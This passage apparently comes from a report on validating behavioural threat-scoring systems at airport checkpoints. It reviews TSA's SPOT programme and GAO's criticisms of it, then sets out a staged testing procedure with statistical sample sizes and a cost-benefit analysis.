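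The reasons for arrest fit this explanation. Every randomly selected passenger whom police arrested had false documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item. Most of the arrested passengers who had been selected for their behaviour had neither, and were held for outstanding warrants, public drunkenness, suspected illegal entry or disorderly conduct. Officers can notice drunkenness without a 94-item checklist, and they find warrants only by checking names.

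SPOT's advantage over random selection ranged from 4 to 52 times, depending on the outcome. The 52 is almost certainly for arrests, because 52 times the random group's arrest rate of 1 in 10,000 is about 0.5%, close to the 0.6% of referred passengers whom police arrested in 2011 and 2012. The random group had only about seven arrests, so chance alone could make that ratio much too high or too low. Arrests also raised the ninefold figure, because any arrest counted as a high-risk outcome. According to GAO, the study reported that without arrests SPOT was only slightly more likely than random selection to find false documents and illegal items. That is hard to reconcile with a range that starts at 4, and GAO's public report omits the detailed results that could explain the discrepancy. The checklist may have had some real advantage, but nobody knows how large it was.

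### The replies from TSA and Homeland Security

TSA and the department accepted that the study had limitations but denied that these changed its conclusion. In a letter to a congressman, TSA (2011) called it the most thorough analysis of behavioural screening to date and said that no other counterterrorism programme was known to have had its accuracy evaluated so rigorously. That may well have been true, and GAO called the study a useful first step. But a thorough study can still include a biased comparison, and AIR's own report said that SPOT needed further research to validate it fully.

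AIR knew that officers might treat the groups differently and trained them to search everyone in the same way. TSA used the same officers to select and search both groups so that normal security coverage would continue. These were sensible precautions, but the trained officers still knew why they were searching each person, and the problem with the points would have gone away only if they had treated both groups equally in practice.

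The department also told GAO that an independent committee of 12 researchers and law enforcement professionals agreed with the study's conclusion. The committee had met for one day. For security reasons, TSA did not let committee members see the checklist, the data or the final report, and several said this had hampered their work. Some members had advised AIR to leave out some of its results or move them to an appendix.

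GAO and the department also disagreed about the individual signs. AIR had analysed 247,630 referrals from 2006 to 2010 and found that 14 of 41 signs were associated with a high-risk outcome. GAO repeated the analysis on the full set and found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among passengers without a high-risk outcome. The department replied that GAO's statistics had introduced errors. GAO answered that it had used AIR's own techniques before extending them, and that the data were too unreliable for either analysis because the database could record only eight behaviours per passenger.

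The data set included only passengers who had already been referred, mostly for some combination of signs. The 20 negative signs were less common among high-risk passengers than among other referred passengers, but they could still be more common among high-risk passengers than in the queue as a whole. The same limitation applies to any seller's test that includes only people its system has flagged.

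When critics asked why so many arrests concerned immigration, TSA replied that somebody in the country illegally fears that a checkpoint may expose them, as somebody planning to harm an aircraft may. Officers respond to that fear but cannot tell from it whether a person has a bomb or lacks a visa. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the officers were detecting fear of discovery, and their success with immigrants is evidence about attackers only if attackers are frightened too. The JASON scientists had objected in 2008 to treating such arrests as proof, and SPOT never produced data that could answer their objection.

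The department also argued that GAO had ignored research on what people say, although talking to passengers was a large part of the officers' work. GAO replied that the conversation began only after officers had selected a passenger, and that passengers did not have to answer. Research on good questions therefore could not support the selection itself. Finally, the department warned that cutting SPOT could weaken the other layers of airport security. GAO replied that TSA had no measures of what SPOT contributed to those layers.

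### What officers found in daily use

The counts from ordinary operation have no random comparison group, but they are large. The figures for 2004 to 2008 come from GAO's 2010 audit and cover all SPOT airports. The figures for fiscal years 2011 and 2012 come from GAO's 2013 audit and cover 49 of the airports most at risk.

| | 2004–2008 | 2011–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers referred for a search | 151,943 | about 61,000 |
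| Passed on to the police | 14,104 (9.3%) | about 8,700 (14%) |
| Arrested | 1,083 (0.7%) | 365 (0.6%) |

In the earlier period, 427 arrests were for being in the country illegally, 209 for outstanding warrants, 166 for fraudulent documents and 125 for suspected drugs. TSA identified no direct link to terrorism in any of these cases, and SPOT officials said they did not know whether the programme had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist. TSA later said that 50 to 60 referrals had gone to other agencies to check for such links, but it could not document the number and rarely learned the outcome.

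The programme cost nearly $400 million over the two later years. The 49 airports made about three-quarters of all referrals, so if referrals elsewhere led to arrest equally often, the programme spent roughly $800,000 per arrest. Many of those arrested posed no threat to an aircraft. TSA's best defence of the spending was that visible officers deter attackers. That is possible, but TSA had no data on deterrence, and the argument would justify having officers present rather than having them use the checklist.

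GAO also looked for people whom SPOT should have found. At least 16 people later linked to six terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports, on at least 23 occasions. One boarded at Newark in August 2008 to train with al-Qaeda in Pakistan for an attack on the New York subway. These cases are weak evidence against the checklist. GAO could not confirm that officers were on duty at the checkpoints these people used, and they were travelling to training camps or battlefields, not attacking the plane. Officers also referred so few passengers that, even with a ninefold advantage, they would have had less than a 2% chance of referring any of these people in 23 passages. GAO suggested studying checkpoint video of such travellers to see whether they had shown any of the signs. TSA agreed that this might help but pointed out that it did not own the cameras.

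### The officer, the airport and the passenger's appearance

A passenger's score should not depend on which officer is watching. Willis told Congress that officers, on average, used the signs at about the same rate whatever the year, season or size of airport. But individual officers differed widely. GAO found that they made between 0 and 26 referrals per 160 hours worked, and that at least 76 of 2,199 officers had no part in any referral in two years.

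The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than anything else GAO tested. TSA suggested that airports differ in their passengers and airlines, and in how readily the police respond. Some of the variation could therefore be legitimate, but TSA could not supply data for the same period to test this. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that officers could interpret some of the signs differently. Software would remove this problem by applying the same rule every time, but that consistency would not show that the rule is right.

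Pressure for results also affected who was searched. At Newark, most officers told investigators in 2010 that managers cared only about raising the number of referrals and police calls. The investigators concluded that one manager had directed officers to profile passengers by race or nationality to a limited extent, and TSA dismissed that manager. In Boston in 2012, officers accused colleagues of picking people by ethnic appearance to increase their numbers. The department's inspector general found no sign of racial profiling to meet quotas, but did find evidence of "appearance profiling".

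Five of the 25 officers told GAO that they had seen profiling at their airport, and the other 20 had not. Nobody could check how widespread profiling was because the referral database did not record race.

AIR compared SPOT only with random selection, which makes the ninefold figure hard to interpret. In the small foreign airport study that GAO reviewed, behaviour selection lost its advantage once the researchers matched passengers on appearance. If SPOT officers partly chose people by appearance, and some of the groups they favoured were more likely to have immigration problems, SPOT would beat random selection even if the behaviours had no predictive value. A comparison group matched on appearance would have tested for this, as long as officers searched it equally thoroughly.

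### Eight indicators out of 36

After the 2013 audit, TSA cut the programme's funding and shortened the list of signs to 36. It also collected 178 sources to support them. GAO checked every one in 2017 and found that only three gave valid evidence for the signs TSA had attached to them:

| What TSA cited | Sources |
|---|---|
| News articles, opinion pieces, presentations, screenshots of medical websites | 137 |
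| Publications that described research without presenting any | 21 |
| Original research below accepted standards | 5 |
| Sound research that did not apply to the sign in question | 12 |
| Sound research that did apply | 3 |

Those three references supported eight of the 36 signs, leaving 28 without valid evidence. The 28 may still be useful, since perhaps nobody has studied them properly. A list of 178 references can look like a scientific foundation even when few of them provide valid evidence. A buyer who receives a long bibliography from a seller can do what GAO did and ask, for each feature in the score, which study measured it and in whom.

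Two months later GAO reported that TSA had data on how well its baggage screening, checkpoint screening and explosives dogs worked, but none for behaviour detection. By then the White House had proposed abolishing the officers' posts in its 2018 budget. The screeners' union, AFGE, objected and wanted the programme expanded. It said these officers were the only TSA security watching the area between ticketing and check-in, which attackers had targeted at Brussels airport. That was a reason to post officers there, whether or not they scored passengers' behaviour.

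In August 2019 the DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) reported that TSA had eliminated the behaviour detection officer post and had "largely stopped" referring travellers for extra screening on the basis of behaviour. Some referrals may therefore have continued, and it is unclear whether TSA still makes any in 2026.

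## Design the validation needed before operational use

SPOT operated for more than a decade, and its one large trial compared two groups of passengers whom officers had chosen and searched differently. A buyer can avoid this problem by testing in stages. Cheap tests come early because they can rule out a product within weeks, and real travellers are searched only near the end. The table applies this approach to an airport that screens 30,000 people a day and wants to use a threat score to pick some of them for a full search. The pass marks are examples that an agency would replace with its own.

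| Stage | Question | Pass mark | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Whom must the score find, and how well? | A signed target, action and limit for each error rate | Nobody can name a fact that would prove an alert right |
| Repeat measurement | Does the same calm person get the same score? | Another day or device shifts scores by less than 0.1 standard deviations | Scores scatter as much within one person as between people |
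| New people and places | Does it work on people the developers never recorded? | No alerts among 3,000 harmless people | It works only for familiar speakers or sites |
| Mock threats | Does it catch people with something to hide? | At least 200 of 250 caught | Testers who try to beat it mostly succeed |
| Shadow mode | How often would it flag real travellers? | At most 12 alerts in 194,000 travellers | Meeting the limit means missing most mock threats |
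| Field trial | Do alerts find more than random picks and trained interviewers do? | A clear lead over both, with the same search for everyone | No lead |
| Monitoring | Does it still work? | At least 42 of 60 new mock threats caught each quarter | A failed quarter, or the end date |

### Write the requirements before seeing any data

In the example, the target is a person trying to get a hidden weapon through the checkpoint, and an alert leads to a search of body and bags. The agency wants a sensitivity of at least 80% and a false-positive rate below 1 in 10,000. At those limits, there would be about three false alerts a day, and if 1 traveller in 100,000 is a target, about one alert in 14 would be correct. An agency that considers 13 needless searches for each useful one too many needs a stricter limit, and it should work this out before it buys anything.

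The order matters because anyone who has seen the results can pick a threshold, a target or a set of exclusions that makes the product look better than it is, as the equation fitted to Vericator's recordings showed. The document should also state how testers will count inconclusive verdicts, failed recordings and confessions. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, advise testers to agree all adjustments with the seller, including the decision threshold, before they collect data. Their guide covers systems that recognise people by fingerprint, face or voice, but much of it also applies to threat and intent scoring.

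The hardest part of validation is establishing the ground truth. Kühne and Paul (2024), in *Gut Feelings and Algorithms*, observed security work at German airports and interviewed researchers who are trying to automate the detection of harmful intent. One researcher explained the method with an imaginary set of 2,000 people who had lied. The developers collect facial expressions, blood flow and other signals, then "assume there is some sort of separation" between liars and others. The algorithm then sorts new people into a "lie class". A buyer needs to know whether this separation exists, but a model trained this way will sort people whether or not it does.

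Another researcher, working on body posture, described labelling as a compromise between time, staff and money. In theory, a group of people who label the same pictures should reach an objective truth, or at least a "tolerance range" that counts as the truth. This works for the position of an elbow, which people can see in the picture and agree on, but agreement on the label "hostile" shows only that the labellers share an idea of what hostility looks like. Kühne and Paul also found that researchers add existing databases to their own, although the databases come from different fields and rely on different cues for deception.

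A buyer can avoid the problem by requiring tests whose correct answers come from outside the voice or picture, such as a weapon found in a search or a role that a computer assigned at random. The jail study in which voice analysis caught only about 15% of deceptive subjects did this well. Prisoners answered questions about recent drug use, and blood tests showed who had lied, so nobody had to judge whether a prisoner sounded dishonest. Davis and colleagues add that the analysis produced roughly nine false alarms for every four hits.

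### Measure the same person twice

About 100 calm volunteers come in on two days, at least a week apart, and go through the same interview or walk past the same camera position. Each time, the testers record them on two sets of equipment. Mansfield and Wayman advise separating sessions by days, weeks or even months, depending on the application, and warn that some volunteers will not return, so the agency should recruit more than it needs. Hardly any of these people should raise an alert, so the testers compare their scores rather than the number of alerts.

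Small shifts in scores can greatly increase false alerts because the threshold is far from an ordinary score. If harmless people's scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1 in 10,000 of them is 3.7 standard deviations above their average. Suppose a new microphone raises every score by half a standard deviation. The threshold is then 3.2 standard deviations above the average, about 6.4 harmless people in 10,000 exceed it, and the airport has 19 false alerts a day instead of 3. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations adds only one or two a day, so the table uses that as the limit.

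If one person's scores on two devices typically differ by half a standard deviation, a test with 100 volunteers can estimate the average shift between devices to within 0.1 standard deviations, and a test with 400 can estimate it to within 0.05. Technicians can correct a steady shift by recalibrating each microphone, but they can't correct random scatter this way. If a calm person's score varies as much over a few days as scores vary between people, there is little point in testing the product on smugglers.

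### Test on people and places the developers never recorded

Mansfield and Wayman distinguish a technology evaluation on stored recordings, a scenario evaluation in a simulated application, and an operational evaluation at a real site. They suggest that an agency can run all three in that order to narrow its options. In a technology evaluation, the developers must not have seen the test data, and the data should be neither too hard nor too easy for the products. For a threat score, the test recordings should therefore have new speakers, cover at least the airport's main languages, and use cameras and rooms from other sites.

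The size of such a test follows from simple probability. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance that N harmless people all pass is (1 − f)ᴺ. Testers want to know how high f could be before a clean result becomes implausible, so they set this chance to 5%, which gives f ≈ 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. NIST (2015), the US standards institute, lists among its sources a 1983 medical article with the apt title "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything Allright?" The answer depends on N:

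| Harmless people tested, no alerts | False-positive rate shown, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | below 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | below 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | below 1 in 10,000 |
| 333,000 | below 9 in a million |

The last row shows the maximum false-alert rate, given earlier, for half of all alerts to be right at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Few sellers can recruit 30,000 volunteers, let alone 333,000, so a system passes this stage if it screens 3,000 people without an alert. The remaining evidence comes from shadow mode.

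The rule applies to the number of independent people tested. If a seller cuts the speech of 300 people into 30,000 clips and reports no alerts, the result does not establish a rate below 1 in 10,000, because 100 clips of one voice tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test shows only that the rate is below 1 in 100, the same as testing one clip from each of the 300 people. Mansfield and Wayman similarly note that ten samples from each of a hundred people are worth less than one sample from each of a thousand. They still recommend collecting several samples per person, since these cost little and help a bit, but only after recruiting as many people as possible.

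Another rule of thumb from the same guide applies to error rates by group. To be 90% confident that a true error rate lies within 30% of the observed one, testers must see at least 30 errors. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes 300,000 people in each group. If testers temporarily lower the threshold until about 5% of harmless people raise an alert, 600 people per group are enough, and a group with double the average rate stands out clearly. A product with similar error rates across groups at 5% could still have different rates at 1 in 10,000, so testers can use this check to reject a product but not to approve it.

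Volunteers are a skewed sample. People with regular jobs, physically disabled people and people with unusual features may be missing, and those who object most to the technology rarely volunteer, according to Mansfield and Wayman. Mansfield and Wayman suggest choosing some groups of volunteers at higher rates than others so that the sample includes known problem cases. For a threat score, these would include people who stammer, wheelchair users, people with strong accents in the language of the interview and anxious flyers. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2019), the rules of a working certification scheme, has separate headings for the number of test subjects, their age and gender, and the number of visits. A buyer could start drafting a contract from these headings.

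Clerical mistakes can also decide the outcome of a test. Mansfield and Wayman warn that errors in collecting and labelling data may easily exceed the errors of the device under test. If the false-alarm limit is 1 in 10,000, three mock smugglers wrongly entered as harmless could be counted as false alarms and make a good product fail, so two people should check every entry.

### Stage threats with something at stake

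Vericator caught 3 of 26 smugglers, which puts its true detection rate between roughly 2% and 30%. This uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of smugglers. For a sensitivity s measured on n mock threats, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n). At a sensitivity near 80%, 26 mock threats give a margin of 15 points either way, 100 give 8 points, 250 give 5 and 1,000 give 2.5. The table therefore specifies 250. If the system catches 200 of them, the 95% range for its true sensitivity is about 75% to 85%, for people like these volunteers.

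A computer assigns the roles, and nobody at the checkpoint knows them. The smugglers hide a dummy weapon and earn a substantial sum if they get through, while some of the harmless volunteers have a reason to be tense, such as a connection they might miss. The testers do not tell anyone how to behave, to avoid repeating the FAST trial, where some volunteers had to act shifty. Some smugglers also need to be calm, because Davis and colleagues found in the literature and in expert opinion that both nervousness with sweating and an intense, detached calm can be warning signs of an imminent attack.

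A mock threat also shows whether the system detects smugglers or just deters them. In the jail study, prisoners were only about a third as likely to lie when they knew a computer was analysing their voices. Using a dummy screen, like the foil-covered box, in some interviews would show how much of that effect comes from the belief alone that a computer is analysing them.

Validation should separately test deliberate attempts to beat the system. Davis and colleagues cite polygraph experiments in which people who tried to defeat the test without training failed. When people received brief training, 60% of the examiners' decisions were wrong. In a variant with similar training and stronger incentives to pass, the examiners classified none of the trained people correctly. Results from ordinary volunteers are therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform against a prepared opponent. An independent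 team should try to defeat the product, report its success rate separately and keep its methods confidential. The FIDO Alliance likewise has separate criteria for attacks with fake biometric samples and for ordinary error rates.

The agency should stop if the team gets most of its people through, even if the product did well on everyone else. Davis and colleagues recommend making vulnerability to countermeasures a prime consideration in funding decisions. Travellers can find out what a kiosk does by using it, so a seller's argument that few attackers will train for a system they know nothing about may hold only in the first months.

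### Run it on real traffic while nobody looks

In shadow mode, the software scores real travellers at the intended checkpoint and stores the results in a locked log, hidden from officers, supervisors and travellers. Medical researchers call this a silent trial, and *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) describes it as running an AI system inside the intended operational systems without affecting patient care. Travellers are not searched because of a score, but the agency still needs a legal basis for recording them.

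Shadow mode is good at measuring false alarms because nearly all travellers are harmless. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, about two of 194,000 travellers are targets. Testers can count every alert as false without identifying those two, which slightly overstates the false alarm rate.

The table allows up to 12 alerts, although the rule of three would need only 30,000 travellers with no alert, because that simpler test would often reject a good product. Suppose a product's true rate is 1 false alert in 20,000 travellers, half the agency's limit. Among 30,000 harmless people it would raise 1.5 false alerts on average, and the chance of none is only 22%, so it would fail about four times in five. With 194,000 people and up to 12 alerts allowed, the same product passes about 82% of the time, and the agency can still be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

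At 30,000 travellers a day, this takes less than a week. Shadow mode should still last at least three months, because a week covers little variation in weather and includes many repeat trips by the same commuters. After three months the log covers 2.7 million trips, and a product exactly at the limit will have raised about 270 false alerts. The agency can then calculate a false-alert rate for any group that makes up at least a ninth of the traffic, since 30 errors require 300,000 people. Smaller groups need a longer run or pooled data from several airports.

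The agency can also use the logs to measure things that no laboratory test covers, such as how many travellers the software fails to score, whether alerts cluster at one gate, and how often the same person triggers an alert twice. If the alert rate is too high, the agency may raise the threshold, but it must then recount how many of the recorded mock threats the software catches. If most of them now get through, no setting meets both requirements, and the project should end.

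Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review of silent trials in medicine, which found no clear guidelines and huge variation in how researchers run the trials and what they measure. The agency therefore has to write its own rules on who may open the log and when.

### Search alerts and random picks in exactly the same way

Shadow mode cannot show how many threats the software misses, because nobody searches the people it passes. Ordinary operation has a related problem, verification bias, which can make a poor system look excellent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weaker product screens 100,000 travellers for a more common target, and 200 of them carry contraband. The software flags 80 of the smugglers, a sensitivity of 40%, and 4% of the harmless people. Officers search everyone flagged and find all 80 smugglers. Routine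 checks catch 6 of the 120 smugglers the software missed. The agency then knows of only 86 smugglers, 80 of whom were flagged, and would calculate a sensitivity of 93% instead of 40%.

Officers can correct this by searching a random sample of those who passed. Suppose a computer picks 5% of them and officers again find 6 smugglers. Each represents about 20 smugglers who passed, so about 120 passed and the sensitivity is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Finding 6 smugglers can therefore give a sensitivity of 93% or 40%, depending on how officers chose whom to search. Because 6 is a small number, the true figure could be anywhere from about 23% to 65%, but even 65% is far below 93%.

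In the field trial, a computer tells officers to search a person. Some instructions follow an alert, and others come from a random draw that ignores the scores. The officers don't know which is which, and they follow one checklist with a minimum time. They either check everyone's name against police records or check no one's, and the researchers count objects and false documents, not arrests. SPOT's trial failed on these points. After each search, the officer guesses why the computer chose the person. If the guesses are right clearly more often than expected by chance, the blinding has failed. Colleagues carrying dummy items in both groups can test whether the searches are equally thorough.

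The better the product, the fewer searches the trial needs. In the example, a product that just meets the requirements would raise about 290 alerts in three months, and about 22 of them would lead to a hidden weapon. An equal number of random searches would almost certainly find none, so the difference would be obvious. For a weaker product, showing that alerts triple the chance of finding something that 1 traveller in 750 carries takes about 5,900 searches in each group, and showing a 1.5-fold advantage takes about 59,000. A seller who claims very high accuracy should therefore welcome a field trial, since it would be short.

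The share of weapon carriers in the random group who had raised an alert also gives a direct estimate of sensitivity. Carriers are so rare that this estimate requires a very large number of random searches. The last column assumes one officer and 13 minutes per search, the time TSA gave for a SPOT referral.

| Base rate | Random searches to include 30 targets | Random searches to include 250 targets | Officer hours for 30 targets |
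|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 750 | 22,500 | 187,500 | about 4,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 million | 65,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 million | 25 million | 650,000 |

Even after 3 million full searches, 30 targets would fix a sensitivity near 80% only to within about 14 points.

Random selection is the minimum comparison. The product also has to beat trained interviewers, since an agency could hire more of them with the same money. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes QUADAS-C, a tool for judging studies that compare two tests, including a model against a clinician and a clinician with and without a model. Reviewers use it to check whether the same people took both tests or were randomly assigned to one, and whether the people interpreting one test knew the result of the other. At a checkpoint, an interviewer would talk to each traveller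 and record a decision before the score becomes available. Staff would then search equal numbers of travellers selected by the interviewer and by the score, and the researchers would count what each set of searches finds.

A trial comparing the software with human interviewers should let the interviewers ask ordinary questions. Otherwise it will make the software look better than it is. Kühne and Paul describe a screener at a German airport who saw a suspicious object in an X-ray image and was inclined to trigger the highest alarm. The supervisor asked the passenger, who explained that it was an e-cigarette. Human staff also constantly compare what they see with what is normal at that place and time, while a trained model applies patterns learned from other situations.

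People whom officers search without finding anything deserve decent treatment, and how they are treated also affects whether the public accepts the trial. Davis and colleagues propose six measures: openness about the system, explanations, apologies, compensation such as a travel voucher, quick correction of wrong records, and steps to remove the stigma of being searched. Random selection already removes that stigma, because a search no longer means that somebody found the person suspicious.

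### What can stand in for a real attacker

Field trials cannot measure sensitivity to real attackers, because attacks are too rare to supply a sample. A search can show that a traveller has a hidden weapon, but not what he intended to do with it. A buyer can therefore only measure how well the system detects a substitute for real attackers.

Smugglers are the closest substitute for attackers in one respect, because they face prison if an officer catches them. But they may be used to the risk and motivated by money, whereas a suicide attacker expects to die. Researchers also know only about the smugglers who were caught. If skilled smugglers are calmer, sensitivity estimated from arrests will be too high. Random searches reduce this problem but don't remove it, because an officer with 13 minutes to search can also miss well-hidden goods.

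Covert testers, who carry dummy weapons through a working checkpoint, are the only substitute for real attackers that tests the whole screening process, from the microphone to the officer's search. An agency can send as many as it likes, and it knows what each one is carrying. But testers know they face no serious consequences if caught. If the software responds to fear, it will probably catch a smaller share of testers than of frightened amateur attackers, and nobody knows whether it would catch trained attackers more or less often than testers.

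Past cases involve the kind of people that screening is meant to detect. Davis and colleagues call for researchers to test promising methods on data about past hostile acts and ask whether a method would have helped often enough to be valuable. They also mention that the Department of Homeland Security was analysing years of airport video that included real and attempted attacks. Recollections are much weaker evidence. The ticket agent who served Mohamed Atta on the morning of 11 September 2001 later spoke of his angry-looking eyes, and US customs officers said that Ahmed Ressam, who was bringing explosives from Canada in 1999, had acted "hinky". Both accounts come from people who already knew what had happened, and neither includes a count of harmless travellers who looked angry or shifty around the same time.

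A fair test would score everyone in old footage of attackers, and the operators would not know whom to look for. The test would still include few attackers. If the software flagged 8 of 10, its true sensitivity could lie anywhere between 44% and 97%. The test would also combine different kinds of attackers. Davis and colleagues point out that a person who buries a bomb beside a rural road and detonates it from a distance behaves quite differently from someone who carries one into a crowd.

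These substitutes fail in different ways, so a product that catches most smugglers, testers and past attackers deserves more trust than one that catches only volunteers. The buyer should list the results for each group side by side, because an average could hide a sensitivity of 90% for amateurs and 20% for trained testers. The second figure is probably closer to the sensitivity for real attackers.

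### Monitor the system and give it an end date

A scoring system can gradually lose accuracy as voices, cameras and software change. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how researchers evaluate medical AI after development, includes studies of this loss, called drift, and of model updates. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous monitoring that puts patient outcomes, fairness and fit with daily work ahead of narrow performance figures. At a checkpoint, the equivalent measures are what officers find, whom they inconvenience and how long the queue gets.

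The agency can detect a rise in false alerts from the alert log. The example airport expects about 21 a week, so a doubling to 42 would be far outside ordinary variation. The log will not reveal a fall in sensitivity, because the number of alerts stays much the same and missed weapons are not recorded. The agency therefore has to keep sending mock threats through screening, for example 60 a quarter. If sensitivity is still 80%, the software will catch about 48 of them, and fewer than 42 in only about one quarter in 40. If sensitivity has dropped to 60%, it will catch fewer than 42 more than nine times in ten. The agency should also continue a small number of random searches, because without them verification bias returns as soon as normal operation begins.

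The agency should run each new version of the software on the old mock-threat recordings as a quick check, then put it through shadow mode again. The contract should require the seller to announce each change, because otherwise the agency may be relying on test results from an earlier version.

The original approval needs to set an end date. On that date the system is switched off unless somebody presents new evidence and a named official signs for another term. SPOT had no end date. The French trial of camera software did, and this forced an independent evaluation and a debate in parliament.

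### Standards worth borrowing

Together, the following standards cover most of the validation procedure, although none was written for threat scores. For biometric devices, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 19795-1* (2006) has an annex on test size that includes the rule of three, the rule of 30 and the number of comparisons needed to support a claimed error rate. The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), replaced it. Ground truth is easier to establish for biometrics than for threat scores, because testers know whose finger is on the sensor, but Mansfield and Wayman concede that it is still difficult to establish in an operational evaluation.

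Medicine has the best rules for reporting. STARD is a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, and *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items. More than 240 people took part in the consensus process. The new items cover the handling of data sets, the AI system and its evaluation, and bias. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* also includes a test's intended use and how it fits into the existing workflow, which for a threat score means the action that follows an alert. A buyer could demand a completed checklist with every accuracy claim.

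QUADAS-3, released in February 2026, is a tool for judging such studies. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers first describe the ideal accuracy trial for their question. They then check each accuracy figure separately for bias in the participants, the test, the target condition and the analysis, because one study can contain both a sound figure and a misleading one. Brown and colleagues' Vericator report, for example, includes a fair live test and an equation that makes accuracy look better than it is. For trials of AI in use, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* lists further items that apply directly here, including the algorithm version, how input data are handled, how people and the AI interact, and an analysis of errors.

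These standards may not be followed. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices that US regulators had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials, and three had evidence of clinical effectiveness from an evaluation. According to epocrates, the researchers want regulators to require tests on representative past data, then studies in the daily workflow, then trials in several hospitals that measure outcomes. That sequence is close to the one proposed here for checkpoints, and security agencies that followed it would be ahead of much of medicine.

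Certification of explosives detectors is the closest model in aviation security for validating these systems. A laboratory can hide real explosives in suitcases and count how many a machine finds, so a government can set a detection rate and a false-alarm rate and certify only machines that meet both. An agency validating an intent-scoring system can also use an independent laboratory, test a fixed version and keep the test cases from the manufacturer, but it has no equivalent of the real explosives because a laboratory can't give volunteers real hostile intent.

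For sensitive data, Davis and colleagues also suggest that a trusted party could hold the recordings and run every test itself, so that sellers never see them and the agency never has to publish them. They recommend regular peer review, within a classified circle if necessary, and note that national laboratories and academies have done such work for decades. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to keep outsiders from checking the figures. But the reviewers need full access, which TSA's committee on SPOT did not have.

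### The objection that threats will not wait

Davis and colleagues support sustained testing but call it "indefensible" to require full scientific validation before advanced methods are used. They argue that experiments are slow and only sometimes feasible, while attacks are a present danger. They cite the psychologist Paul Ekman, whose research influenced SPOT and who objected before Congress that al-Qaeda would not pause for three years while methods were tested.

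This argument assumes that the new layer of security would stop an attacker. If it doesn't, delay does no harm, and an early start takes officers away from work that may be more useful. Most of the procedure takes months. The repeat measurements need a few weeks, and a large airport can collect shadow data on millions of trips in a season. The existing scanners and officers stay in place throughout.

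The objection has some merit in a real emergency, and the field trial offers a way to meet it. Every search in the trial, whether it follows an alert or a random draw, could find a weapon. An agency under acute threat could therefore run the field trial and laboratory tests at the same time, as long as it had written its requirements first. It would learn within months whether the alerts did better than chance. If it deployed the system without a random group, it could run it for ten years, as TSA did with its officers, and still not know.

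## Decide whether to use, restrict or refuse the system

Even a product that passes every stage of validation will usually flag more harmless people than threats, so the agency has to decide whether detecting a threat is worth the false alerts. The case for use is stronger than the number of false alerts makes it look. Suppose a bomb on an airliner would kill 200 people. At $10 million per life, somewhat below the value US regulators use, the loss is $2 billion. A ten-minute check costs perhaps $20 in the officer's and the traveller's time. With TruthAI's reported 90% detection rate and 4% false alert rate, and one attacker in 100,000 travellers, officers check about 4,400 harmless people for each attacker the software flags. Those checks cost about $89,000, and most travellers would accept a ten-minute delay to prevent a bombing.

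To put this argument in symbols, let B be the benefit of a hit and C the cost of a false alert. As before, b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Alerts pay if the benefit from the hits, b × s × B per person screened, exceeds the cost of the false alerts, (1 − b) × f × C. Rearranged, the condition is:

B / C > (1 − b) × f / (b × s)

The left-hand side is $2 billion divided by $20, or 100 million. The right-hand side is the number of false alerts per hit, about 4,400 here. The left-hand side is more than 20,000 times as large, so the condition holds. It would still hold if only one traveller in 2 billion were an attacker.

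### Random selection passes the same test

A system can satisfy the inequality even if it performs no better than chance. If it picks people at random, its sensitivity and false-positive rate are equal, so f and s cancel and B / C only has to exceed 99,999. Random selection therefore passes easily, and so do Vericator's live alerts, which did no better than random selection.

With these numbers, even checking everyone would be worth the money, since it would cost $2 million per attacker, far below $2 billion. But an airport with 30,000 travellers a day would need 5,000 staff hours a day, or 625 eight-hour shifts. The limit is staff time, so a fair test of the software is whether it uses the same hours better than random checks would.

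Suppose each traveller takes t minutes of an officer's time to interview, and a full check takes m minutes. Nearly all alerts are false, so the system uses about t + f × m minutes per traveller. Spent on random checks, that time would cover a share f + t/m of all travellers, and on average the same share of threats. The software therefore does better only if:

s > f + t/m

If interviews take three minutes and checks take ten, t/m is 30%. The table applies this ratio to the systems whose likelihood ratios appeared earlier, assuming both kinds of check are equally thorough.

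| System | Threats it flags | Threats that random checks would cover in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| TruthAI, as reported | 90% | 34% |
| iBorderCtrl, people new to the model | 74% | 54% |
| Human inspector in the Vericator test | 53% | 64% |
| Vericator, live | 15% | 51% |

A kiosk that needs no attendant brings t close to zero, which is an advantage of automation. Vericator would still fail, because its false-positive rate was higher than its sensitivity. SPOT failed a similar comparison of staff hours.

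### What a hit is worth

The $2 billion benefit also depends on the check finding a bomb that nothing else would have found. In the laboratory, people missed 30% of targets when targets were rare. Suppose officers find the bomb on 70% of the attackers the software flags, and the ordinary scanners would have caught 90% of those attackers. The benefit of a hit then falls to 70% of 10% of $2 billion, or $140 million. If one passenger in a billion is an attacker, each hit costs about $890 million in checks, more than six times what it is worth. That rate is plausible for attacks on aircraft, since TSA found no direct link to terrorism in any SPOT arrest over about 2 billion boardings.

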